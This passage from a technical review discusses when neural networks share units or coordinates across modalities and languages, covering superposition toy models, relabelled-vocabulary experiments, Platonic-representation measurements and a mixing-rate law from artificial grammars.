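where νₓ is the ratio for the inputs and ν_y the ratio for the targets. If either ratio is zero, the final directions coincide. The routing task is a case of this kind, because its input domains use separate neurons but its targets agree perfectly.

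The same calculation can be applied to modality instead of color, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. Suppose a concept's raw text and image directions are at right angles, so νₓ = 1. If the target directions have a cosine of 0.8, then ν_y is 1/9 and the final cosine is only 0.5, so fairly similar targets can still leave the directions far from merged. With a target cosine of 0.5, the final cosine is about 0.27.

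A related formula gives a probe's error rate from the cosine. Suppose the two classes are four standard deviations apart along the probe's direction when α = 1. A probe trained in one context and applied in the other, with the activations centered, then misclassifies about 2% of examples at a cosine of 1, 16% at 0.5, and 50%, which is chance, at 0.

The exact solution holds only if the data are strongly symmetric and the last layer is always optimal for the layer below. Under those conditions, extra depth increases alignment, and the scale of the starting weights limits how high alignment gets during training. In very wide ReLU networks, alignment depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. This should make merging harder for text and images, whose raw forms have little in common.

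Yang and colleagues also proved that alignment is weaker after a layer's nonlinearity than before it. They found the same pattern in the vision model DINOv3 and in Gemma 4, so how much sharing a researcher finds depends partly on where in a layer they measure it.

### One modality can also crowd out the other

Gradient descent tends to favour a shared route when each example arrives in only one modality, because the network must be able to answer from either. Many tasks supply both modalities at once, such as video with sound. If one modality is enough to predict the answer, the network may learn to rely on it quickly and then learn less from the other.

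*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) develops the theory of this effect. Suppose a network passes each of two inputs through its own two-layer linear branch and adds the outputs. From very small starting weights, each branch grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the covariance between its input and the target. If both inputs have variance 1 and their covariances with the target are 0.8 and 0.6, the first branch grows large sooner, and the second can then learn only from the error that remains.

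If r is the correlation between the inputs, the second branch's covariance with the remaining error is 0.6 − 0.8r. The ratio of the two learning times is therefore

t₂/t₁ = 1 + (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.8r).

With uncorrelated inputs, the second branch takes a third longer to learn than the first. It takes twice as long at r = 0.5 and six times as long at r = 0.7. At r = 0.75, the second input adds nothing to what the first already provides, and the network never learns to use it. Redundancy between modalities, which makes a shared representation possible, can also stop the network from learning one of them at all. The delay also grows with the depth of the layer at which the two streams join.

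The modality a network learns first can be less useful than the one it learns second. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives a toy case in which the first reduces the error less. This can happen because covariance depends on the scale of the inputs. If the first input above had variance 4 and the two inputs were uncorrelated, the network would still learn it first, but that input would explain only 16% of the target's variance, against 36% for the second.

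Nonlinear networks have a similar problem. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposed that jointly trained networks rely on whichever modality is fastest to learn from. For networks that combine their modalities late, *Modality Competition* (2022) gave a theoretical account of why joint training can do worse than training on the best single modality. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) still describes this underperformance as frequent, and tries to correct it by using probes to find the weaker encoder and increasing that encoder's gradients.

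## Does a shortage of capacity force a network to share?

A network that stores "dog" separately for photographs and text needs room for both copies, and it needs weights to connect each copy to everything it has learned about dogs. A small network should therefore merge the copies to save space, while a large one has room to keep both. If this argument is right, sharing should fall as networks grow. In experiments with language models, sharing fell with model size in one setting and rose with it in another. The theory of superposition also supports the argument less than it first appears to.

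### The cost of a second copy

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the input x lists the values of n features, most of which are zero. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The i-th column of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The offsets b are adjustable. Training minimizes

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

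where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. If each feature is active alone in turn, with a value of 1, the loss becomes

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the error from interference between overlapping directions. Negative interference adds no error because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. Two features can therefore share one axis by pointing in opposite directions. When only one is active, the readout for the other is negative, so it becomes zero. The arrangement fails only when both are active and cancel each other out.

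The fraction of a dimension that feature i takes up is Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)², where Wᵢ is the feature's vector and Ŵᵢ is that vector rescaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all the others takes up a whole dimension, while two features that point in opposite directions take up half a dimension each.

Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together. Features that were always active together ended up at right angles if the network had room for that, and side by side if it didn't. If they were active often enough, the network merged them into a single direction for their sum and lost the difference between them. In one experiment with three such pairs, no pair merged when the features were active on fewer than about 5% of inputs, and all three merged when active on more than about 25%. Features that were never active together ended up in opposite directions.

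### Why separate copies can be cheap

The last result is a problem for the capacity argument because the text and image versions of a concept are often active at different times. To see how much this matters, suppose a network has one dimension left for two features, "dog in text" and "dog in an image", each with a value of 1 when active. Let q be the fraction of dog inputs on which both are active.

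If the two features point in opposite directions, the network rebuilds them perfectly whenever only one is active. When both are active, it outputs zero for each, which gives a squared error of 2, so the average error is 2q. If the network merges them into one direction, its output can't depend on which one is active. When only one is active, the best output is one half for each, which gives a squared error of ½. When both are active, it rebuilds both perfectly, so the average error is (1 − q)/2. With directions of equal length and no offsets, keeping the features separate gives a lower error whenever q is below one fifth. If they are never active together, merging them raises the average error from 0 to ½.

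In a transformer, q may be low even for captioned photographs, because each word and image patch has its own activation, although attention can copy information between them. Like *Toy Models*, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) finds that it matters whether features are active at the same time. It distinguishes interference between features that are active together from interference between features that are active at different times, and concludes that mainly the first kind limits superposition. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of inputs are both active on only 0.01% of them.

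The saving from merging also looks small when we count dimensions. With 1,000 concepts in two modalities, separate copies at right angles need 2,000 dimensions, while shared directions plus the two markers from the earlier four-neuron example need 1,002. But the copies can stay separate and need only 1,000 dimensions if the two copies of each concept point in opposite directions.

If a network stored its text and image features for "dog" as an opposite pair, they would share a subspace completely, but a dog probe trained on text would give images of dogs a score with the wrong sign. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of overlap incidental, because the features reuse the same dimensions only because they rarely occur together, whatever they mean. Structural overlap reflects a relationship between the concepts. A shortage of dimensions can produce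 incidental overlap without structural overlap.

Separating copies packed this way requires a nonlinear step. When two features share one dimension, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly if they are rare enough, but Shi and colleagues report that any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The toy model also omits two reasons for merging. Its loss penalizes merging because the network has to reconstruct each copy separately, whereas a real model often has to give the same answer to a photograph of a dog and the word "dog". The toy model also stores features without computing anything from them. Shi and colleagues note that, for some families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute a set of results than to store them. Even if two copies of "dog" fit into one dimension, the network may still have to learn twice that dogs bark.

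### Shortage brings together features that occur together

In a more realistic version of the toy model, a shortage of dimensions does make directions more alike. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. With 200 dimensions, words on similar subjects formed clusters. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

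Interference can help when features are correlated. If "December" overlaps with "Christmas", one is useful evidence for the other. Using the correlations also allows smaller weights. Storing every word on its own direction and filtering out the interference requires a total squared weight of about 10,000 (one per word), while using the main patterns of co-occurrence requires only about 200 (one per dimension).

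In this experiment, however, the pressure to share comes from words occurring together, which they can do without meaning the same thing. A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" have the same meaning but may rarely appear in the same activation. The result suggests that a shortage of capacity would lead a network to merge them only if the data also connected them.

### English and a relabelled copy of English

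Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested the capacity argument on two languages, which stand in for two modalities here. They trained a small version of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Each of its activations had 64 numbers. The training text was a simplified English New Testament of 228,000 words. They made the second language by adding 2,048 to the identification number of every token, so it had the same grammar and meanings as the first but no words in common with it.

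The sharing score is the average success rate on two tests, sentence retrieval and word translation, at the input layer and at layer 8. A perfect score is 1. Both tests match an item in one language to the item in the other whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. Because the tests compare vectors directly across languages, two languages with the same geometry in different coordinates would fail them.

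Besides increasing the network's width to 768, Dufter and Schütze removed several things the languages had in common. BERT adds a vector to each token to encode its position in the sentence, and in one version each language had its own set of these vectors. In another, they also gave each language its own special symbols, such as the one that marks a hidden word, and stopped BERT from replacing some words at random with words from either language, as it usually does.

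| Change to the setup | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| None | .70 | .58 |
| Separate position codes | .30 | .01 |
| Separate position codes and special symbols, no random words | .12 | .00 |
| Second language in reverse word order | .01 | not reported |

The separated networks still learned to fill in missing words in the training text, so poor learning doesn't explain their low scores. Dufter and Schütze conclude that BERT aligns languages because it has limited parameters and has to use them efficiently.

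Extra width alone had a modest effect. At layer 8, it lowered word translation from .79 to .47 but left sentence retrieval at .97. The large network also trained at a lower learning rate than the small one, so width may not explain the whole difference. Extra width had a much larger effect when the languages had separate position codes. Spare capacity seems to have let the languages separate mainly when they had less in common.

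Scarce capacity isn't enough to force a network to share. Reversing the word order of the English copy almost eliminated sharing, even though the network was small and the reversal preserved the vocabulary and the statistics of which words occur near each other. Dufter and Schütze suspect a conflict with the position codes, because the first word of an English sentence now corresponded to the last word of its copy, whose position varies with sentence length. Photographs and captions line up even less neatly, so a shortage of capacity may do little to merge their features if the network can't learn which parts correspond.

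The timing of the merger gives the capacity argument some support. Sharing rose late in training, after most of the improvement in prediction. Most of the sharing in the small network appeared while performance on new text was still improving, but in the large network it appeared only after that performance had begun to get worse.

### When short of space, networks still kept copies

In a much larger experiment, *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) found that networks can waste scarce capacity on copies even when a merged solution exists. The researchers trained models with between 1.1 million and about a billion parameters on about 131 billion tokens of English web text, far more than is usual for models of this size. They divided the text among up to eight relabelled vocabularies.

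At all six model sizes, more copies of the vocabulary led to a higher final loss. With eight copies, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach the same loss as a model with a single vocabulary. Replacing the second copy with random tokens didn't hurt English performance, but replacing it with Russian did. The models therefore used up capacity on the structure of the second language, not just on its extra tokens.

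The loss from adding vocabularies was avoidable. When Howe and Wingate gave equivalent words the same starting vectors in each copy but let them change independently during training, the model did as well as one trained on a single vocabulary. They also converted a trained single-vocabulary model into one with up to eight vocabularies by copying its word vectors, and it recovered in no more than 2% of the original number of training steps. A merged solution was available and better, but gradient descent didn't reach it from an ordinary random start, even though a shared route can be faster.

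This seems to conflict with the score of .70 that Dufter and Schütze found for their small network. One likely reason is that their two languages contained the same sentences. When they gave each language a different half of the Bible text, the score fell to .25, even with twice as many passes through the data. Howe and Wingate's copies came from different passages, and their main runs also had no weight decay.

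They then added passages that appeared twice, once in each of two vocabularies. The models quickly learned to translate, but with few copies this barely reduced the loss on ordinary text. With eight copies the loss eventually dropped, although in the billion-parameter model this happened only when such pairs made up half the data. Strong weight decay lowered the threshold to six copies in a 15-million-parameter model. An extra loss term that directly rewarded similar activations for the same text removed none of the penalty with two copies, about a quarter with four, and more than 80% with six or eight.

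Adding copies leaves less capacity for each one, so these thresholds are consistent with the idea that shortage encourages sharing. But none of these measures helped with two copies, and text and images are only two modalities. Most of the results come from single training runs, and Howe and Wingate had no definite explanation for the thresholds.

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, found a similar effect when they increased the number of copies. They measured how much text a model trained on one language alone would need to match a multilingual model in that language, and divided this by the amount the multilingual model had seen. A ratio above 1 means that the other languages helped. The ratio was 0.89 with two equally common copies of English and about 1.7 with ten. They suggest that limited capacity pushed the model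 to share, but each of the ten copies also had only a tenth of the text, so a shortage of data could have had the same effect.

A shortage of capacity can also lead one form of the data to displace another. Howe and Wingate trained 35-million-parameter models on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as question-and-answer pairs, or as both. A model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts in biography form. With training on both forms, that figure fell to 18.8%, while recall in question form stayed close to 100%. Giving each form its own vocabulary raised biography recall to 51.5%, so sharing words had made the competition worse, even though both forms contained the same facts. Researchers have found comparable competition between modalities in large joint training runs.

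Ordinary multilingual training can also lower performance. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports that a model of fixed size got worse at correcting informal spelling once it had to cover more than a few languages. With twelve languages, performance fell by about 40% when the amount of training text grew with the number of languages, and by about 52% when the total stayed fixed. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause was a lack of parameters, less training on each language, or interference between them.

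### Do larger models share less?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features across languages as a smaller model did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if spare capacity led to separation. To measure sharing, the researchers took paragraphs and their translations and divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. The increase was especially clear for pairs with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese.

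This result concerns shared units, and all the inputs were text. It also compares two models that may have differed in more than size, and the count depends partly on the dictionary. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more capacity means less sharing.

Part of the answer is that a large model doesn't necessarily have capacity to spare. Dufter and Schütze's large network was oversized for a text of 228,000 words, but they point out that it would be difficult to build one oversized for the 104 Wikipedias on which the standard multilingual BERT was trained. A commercial language model has far more parameters than their network, but it also has far more to learn.

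A model also has to learn an abstract concept before it can share it across languages. Relabelled English corresponds to English word for word, so even a tiny network can find the connection, and extra capacity mainly lets it represent the two separately. English and Chinese have little in common on the surface, and what they share is more abstract, such as the concepts of smallness and opposites that Anthropic found at work in several languages. A better model learns more of these concepts and so has more to share. Schäfer and colleagues suggest something similar about their own models, which aligned English and French no more strongly when one language was much more common than the other. They think the models, at that scale, may have relied on surface features specific to each language.

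Both effects may be visible in their experiments with two copies of English, one of which made up 90% of the text. They trained models with 11 million, 85 million and 303 million parameters. The rarer copy benefited more from the common one in the smallest model than in the middle one, which they attribute to limited capacity. It also benefited much more in the largest model than in the middle one, perhaps because larger models generalize better. Sharing might first fall and then rise as a model grows, but three sizes are too few to establish that pattern.

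Other comparisons of model size give mixed results, partly because they measure different things:

- *Qwen-Scope* (2026) compared features that respond to toxic text in different languages. The overlap was somewhat greater and more stable in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 1.7 billion.
- *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined the parts of models that make verbs agree with their subjects, and found no consistent relationship between model size and similarity across languages.
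- *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) tested whether models gave the same answers to the same questions in different languages. Larger models were more accurate but gained little in consistency or in transfer between languages.

A model could share many features across languages and still answer inconsistently, because other parts of the model turn those features into an answer. The comparisons are therefore compatible, but they show that model size isn't a reliable guide to sharing.

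Network size can also distort measurements of sharing. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates the similarity of two networks that store the same n features along unrelated random directions in m dimensions. On common measures that use raw activations, the similarity is roughly m/(m + n). With 10,000 features, it is about 0.09 for two networks with 1,000 dimensions and 0.29 for two with 4,000, even though each pair represents the same features. A smaller model can therefore appear to share less only because it compresses its features more. Comparisons between text and images inside one model could have the same problem if the model stores them along unrelated directions.

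These tests of size all used text. The nearest equivalent with images is the earlier comparison of DINO encoders, in which the larger encoder showed more sharing but had also trained on more data.

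## What in the data turns similar geometry into shared coordinates?

In the language experiments, networks often kept two copies of the same knowledge unless something in the data connected them. A language model that has never processed a picture and a vision model that has never processed a caption have no such connection, yet researchers have found that they organize their inputs in partly similar ways.

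### Networks trained apart

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks become more alike as they improve, even when they learn from different modalities. Images and text are both partial records of the same world, so a network that models either well enough should also model that world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real objects.

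To test the idea, they ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models, then calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Better vision models also overlapped more with language models. CLIP's image encoders, which were trained with captions, scored higher than encoders trained on images alone.

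The highest score was only 0.16, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap below 1 was mostly noise or a sign of major differences. Researchers working on the hypothesis usually call this score "alignment", but it measures geometric similarity, not coordinate alignment.

They also gave a mathematical argument for convergence. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and each event has exactly one picture and one description. A contrastive learner trains on pairs of observations that occur close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best it can do is to give observations a and b vectors whose inner product, up to a constant, is

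K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is zero if a and b occur together as often as they would by chance. If each occurs in 1% of time windows and they occur together in 0.5%, it is log 50, or about 3.9. Pictures and descriptions of the same events have the same probabilities, so a network trained on either should learn the same inner products.

However, inner products determine the vectors only up to a rotation or reflection. If we rotate all of a network's vectors together, every inner product stays the same, but the direction for "dog" changes. So even in this idealized world, the argument implies the same geometry but not the same coordinates.

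Real captions also leave out much of what a picture shows. When Huh's group compared captions of different lengths for the same images, more detailed captions gave higher alignment scores. The group also expects larger models to converge more, because a larger model is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, whereas the capacity argument for sharing within one network implies that larger models should share less.

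### Does the similarity survive better measurements?

Some of the reported convergence came from how it was measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which a larger network can appear more similar to another one. First, greater width can raise the score on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities among all the items in one network with those in the other. Even for unrelated networks, the expected CKA is above zero and grows roughly with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

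To correct for both, the group shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, and each time repeated the search for the best layers and recalculated the final score. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, then rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), with negative values set to zero. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.14.

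They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only nearby items showed no agreement after correction, so the models matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods and not on a common global geometry.

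*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up scale with sensitivity to distance. The local measure recorded only which items were related, while the global ones also depended on exact distances. With a global measure that records only which items are related, the paper found convergence at both scales after correction. Agreement weakened as distances had to match more closely.

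The measured overlap between models also depends on the size of the test set. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the number of nearest neighbours compared at k = 10 and enlarging the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools.

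When the group instead set k to 1% of the pool, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the pool grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test measured agreement on broad categories. The "local" agreement that remained after Gröger's correction is also agreement on broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether poor captions explained the disagreement on detail. They generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, and correlated the distances between items in a vision model with those in a language model. Longer captions increased the agreement only up to 100–250 words, where it levelled off at 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. The language models agreed closely with each other about fine distinctions, as did the vision models, so each modality had a consistent fine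 structure that the other did not match.

Whether the trend still holds for newer models depends on the captions and the benchmark. When Koepke's group measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests, recent language models fell off the original trend line. The trend partly continued on tests closer to ordinary text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) then repeated the comparison with 21 language models and cleaner captions from DOCCI, a dataset of careful human-written descriptions. Neighbour overlap had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 0.46 on the original Wikipedia captions. Shortening the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Neighbour overlap showed no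 significant correlation with ability at school mathematics. These tests again used ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, so they support the trend for broad categories but not for fine detail.

Separately trained vision and language models still show moderate, repeatable agreement about which broad kinds of thing belong together. With good captions, their overlap exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models they examined had between 1,536 and 5,120.

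### Why this can't show shared units

Two separate networks have no neurons or directions in common, so we can't infer from their similarity whether one network trained on both images and text would use the same unit for a photograph of a dog and the word "dog".

Herbst's comparison with contrastive models shows the difference between similar geometry and shared coordinates. Vision and language models trained separately had more similar neighbourhoods than CLIP's two encoders, even though CLIP's training compares image and text embeddings directly and the separate models have no common coordinates. A newer embedding model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored higher than either.

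Similarity scores also need a comparison with untrained networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured CKA between language models and found an average of 0.61 for trained pairs and 0.86 for randomly initialized ones. A high score therefore need not come from learning, although this result covers only text and Gröger's group had already criticized CKA. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that similarity between two systems doesn't establish what either one represents.

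Similar geometry makes it easier to translate between networks. Huh's group cites work by Merullo and colleagues in which a single linear projection connected a vision model to a language model well enough for captioning and answering questions about images. If two networks arrange the same items in roughly the same shape, a fairly simple map can align them, but something has to determine that map. In late fusion, images with matching text determine it. A network that learns both modalities from the start needs some equivalent, and the most detailed theory of what that might be comes from work on artificial languages.

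### Two languages with the same upper grammar

Doshi and colleagues assume that data have a hidden hierarchy in which the upper levels represent abstract content and are the same in every language, while the lower levels determine how each language expresses that content. They built pairs of artificial languages with this structure.

Each sentence in the main experiments starts as one hidden symbol. That symbol expands into two others, each of those expands into two more, and so on for four levels, which produces 16 tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol has four expansion rules, so only 64 of the 256 possible pairs of children are valid. Each valid pair belongs to a single parent, so a learner that knows the rules can work backwards from the tokens to the hidden symbols.

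The two languages use the same symbols and rules at the upper levels and different ones below. If the split is halfway down, each sentence has four hidden symbols at the split, each of which expands into four tokens. A symbol at the split can expand into any of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 strings in the first language and any of 64 entirely different strings in the second. To produce a translated pair, the researchers generate the upper half of the tree once and complete it separately in each language.

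Because they know the rules, they can also calculate the best possible prediction of the next token. The method, belief propagation, first moves up the tree. At each step it combines what is known about two children into a belief about their parent:

u(b) ∝ Σ u(a₁)u(a₂),

where the sum covers every rule that turns parent b into the pair (a₁, a₂). Suppose the first child is certainly symbol 3 and the second hasn't appeared yet, so all 16 possibilities are equally likely. If parent A has two rules that begin with 3, parent B has one, and no other parent has any, the belief is two thirds A and one third B.

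After reaching the top, the calculation moves back down the branch that leads to the next token. At each level it combines the belief about the parent with what is known about neighbouring branches, until it has a probability for every possible token. With four levels, this takes three steps up and four down.

### Why similarity peaks in the middle layers

In a theoretical network, each layer carries out one of these steps and keeps the earlier results that later steps need. The first steps use rules that belong to one language. The middle steps work on hidden symbols that both languages share, so a sentence and its translation produce similar activations there. The last steps return to language-specific rules, because the network has to output a token in one language. Similarity therefore rises and then falls across the layers. It never becomes perfect, because the middle layers still carry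 low-level information that the network needs to finish the sentence.

Eight-layer transformers trained on the same languages showed this pattern, with higher middle-layer similarity when the languages shared more levels of the grammar. The similarity was weak with little training data, because transformers learn these grammars from the tokens upwards and had not yet reached the shared levels. It was also weaker when one of the languages was rare in the data.

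Two transformers, each trained on only one of the languages, had a similar peak. The structure of the data is therefore enough to produce similar geometry, without shared weights or contact between the languages. This could explain why separate vision and language models agree.

The theory also led to a new prediction about real language models. If each layer adds abstract information while carrying forward surface detail from the previous layer, removing the part that a linear map can predict from the previous layer should expose what two languages share. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, removing this part increased the similarity between English sentences and their Polish or Romanian translations in most layers.

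Similarity doesn't have to peak in the middle of the network. In these artificial languages every tree has the same shape, so a network can skip the steps back down and combine all its upward results at once. Transformers trained without mixed sentences moved towards this shortcut, and their similarity peaked near the output. Training on mixed sentences favoured the longer calculation, probably because the network then has to determine which language's rules apply to each part.

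### Mixed sentences and the 1/ε law

The theoretical network stores the two languages in perpendicular blocks, yet reproduces the similarity the researchers measured in transformers. To find out when real training produces shared coordinates, they trained a probe to read a hidden symbol at the split in one language, then tested the probe on the other.

They also varied how often the languages were mixed. For each hidden symbol at the split, they replaced the tokens below it with an equivalent string from the other language with probability ε. With ε = 0, as described earlier, the probe never transferred well, however much data was used. With ε above zero, it transferred well once the training set was large enough, and the number of sentences needed was roughly proportional to 1/ε.

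A network can learn that two strings have the same hidden parent only if it sees them in enough informative combinations with other strings. Combinations that span both languages occur only in mixed sentences, so the amount of such evidence in a training set of P sentences is proportional to εP. If ε falls, P has to rise by the same factor to provide as much evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that probes begin to transfer after 100,000 sentences when ε is 0.1. If ε falls to 0.01, the network needs about a million sentences. For the table, we assume that each sentence has four parts that can switch language independently.

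| Mixing rate ε | Sentences needed (P) | εP | Sentences with both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | about 34,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 39,000 |
| 0 | no amount is enough | 0 | 0 |

The network sees a similar number of mixed sentences in the first two cases. The other 960,000 or so sentences in the second case can improve its knowledge of each language but add almost nothing that connects the two. Raising the proportion of mixed sentences could therefore produce shared coordinates with much less training than collecting more of everything. The simple proportional relationship holds only for small ε, because at ε = 0.5 the languages are already mixed as thoroughly as possible.

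Other kinds of connection besides mixed sentences probably work too. The small BERT trained on English and relabelled English aligned the two far less when the researchers removed its shared position codes and the occasional random words from either language. The 1/ε law describes small transformers and languages with identical upper rules. It gives a ratio between training sets, not the number of examples a commercial model would need.

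### What could play this part for images?

Doshi's group suggests that images and text could be two surface forms of a shared upper hierarchy, but tested only artificial and natural languages, so applying the 1/ε law to images is speculative. Applying it also requires training examples that make the model use information from one modality to predict something in the other.

An image followed by its caption is the most obvious candidate. To predict the word "dog" in the caption, a generative model has to use the image patches that show the dog, so training rewards it for connecting the two. The order may matter, because a model that predicts only text tokens gets no such reward when the image comes after the caption. A captioned image presents the same content twice, as a sentence and its translation do, whereas a mixed sentence presents it only once.

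Web pages that interleave text and pictures may be closer to mixed sentences. In a recipe, a photograph can show a step that the text doesn't describe, and the next paragraph may depend on it. The image then replaces a piece of text, much as a string from one artificial language replaces a string from the other. But many web images are only decorative, so the share of pages with pictures would overstate the effective mixing rate.

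Text inside pictures also links words to objects, as when a photograph of a bakery includes a sign that reads "bakery". This could help explain why the largest DINO encoder, which never trained on captions, showed some transfer between photographs and written words. To connect images with typed text, which reaches a model as tokens, the model also needs examples that link written words in images to text tokens, such as scanned pages with transcripts.

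Even if researchers agreed on which examples count, ε would be hard to estimate. One image may become hundreds of tokens, and a caption may mention only three of the thirty objects in a photograph. The rate could also vary by concept. "Dog" appears in many captions, while "inflation" rarely corresponds to anything visible, so if the law holds, common visible concepts should merge first. The theory also covers only models that predict the next token. Doshi's group leaves methods like CLIP, which train embeddings to match, for future work.

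### Can unpaired images and text merge?

The result for ε = 0 suggests that a network given separate collections of images and text shouldn't develop shared coordinates. Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) report evidence partly against this in *Better Together*. They trained a network on images and text in turn, without information about which text belonged to which image. Each modality had its own encoder, which fed into layers shared by both. In one version, separate decoders then reconstructed the input or predicted its next piece. In the other, a shared classifier predicted labels for both modalities.

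Adding text improved the network's accuracy on images. In the version without labels, accuracy rose on all eight datasets, by about 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. In the version with labels, average accuracy over nine image datasets rose from 45.5% to 51.4% when the network had only one labelled photograph per class. Text on unrelated subjects gave no improvement, so the benefit came from the text's content, not just from extra training.

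They also looked for individual neurons that responded to both modalities, using 690 television clips and the lines spoken in them. They correlated each neuron's activation on a clip with its activation on the matching line. Several neurons had much higher correlations than any neuron in an untrained network, and the correlations grew during training, although the network never learned which line went with which clip. This is evidence that the two modalities share units, which similar geometry alone can't show.

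It is still weaker evidence than a successful probe transfer. The clips came from a dataset for detecting sarcasm, and a neuron's activity could be correlated across modalities because it responds to something broad, such as the tone of a scene. The images and text also matched unusually well as collections, since they came from the same television scenes. In the version with labels, the "unpaired" images and text were still connected, because a photograph and a sentence about the same breed of dog share a label, and the researchers set the classifier's starting weights from the average text embedding of each class.

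Gupta and colleagues also prove, under linear assumptions, that unpaired text can help a model learn about images. Images and text both provide noisy measurements of some of the same quantities, so independent text measurements add information about those quantities. If 100 image measurements estimate a quantity with a variance of 0.01, adding 100 equally precise text measurements reduces the variance to 0.005, even if none of the text describes any of the images.

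However, the proof assumes that the learner already knows how each measurement depends on the common quantities. A learner that didn't know whether a text measured a dog's size or its age, or on which scale, would first have to find out, which is the problem of matching coordinates. The theorem therefore shows what unpaired data can contribute once the coordinates are matched, but not how a network matches them.

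One of their experiments shows how much an existing match between the encoders helps. On a dataset of pet photographs, they estimated how many words of unpaired text improved the classifier as much as one extra image. It took about 1,034 words with separately trained encoders and about 228 with CLIP's encoders, which had already learned to match images and text.

These results suggest that a network can develop some shared units without explicit mixing, at least when the two collections cover very similar content. They don't refute Doshi's results, because Gupta's encoders had mostly learned useful features before the shared training began, the datasets were narrow, and a network can have some correlated neurons even when a probe fails to transfer.

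### Mixing within an example

A training set can contain many images and a lot of text without combining them in any single example. In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) compared training on this kind of data with training on examples that contain both. They first gave models two contradictory pieces of evidence and a question whose answer depended on them. Models noticed the contradiction up to 90% of the time when both pieces were text or both were images, but as little as 3% of the time when one was text and the other an image. They had similar trouble with contradictions between English and Chinese, although they handled each language well by itself.

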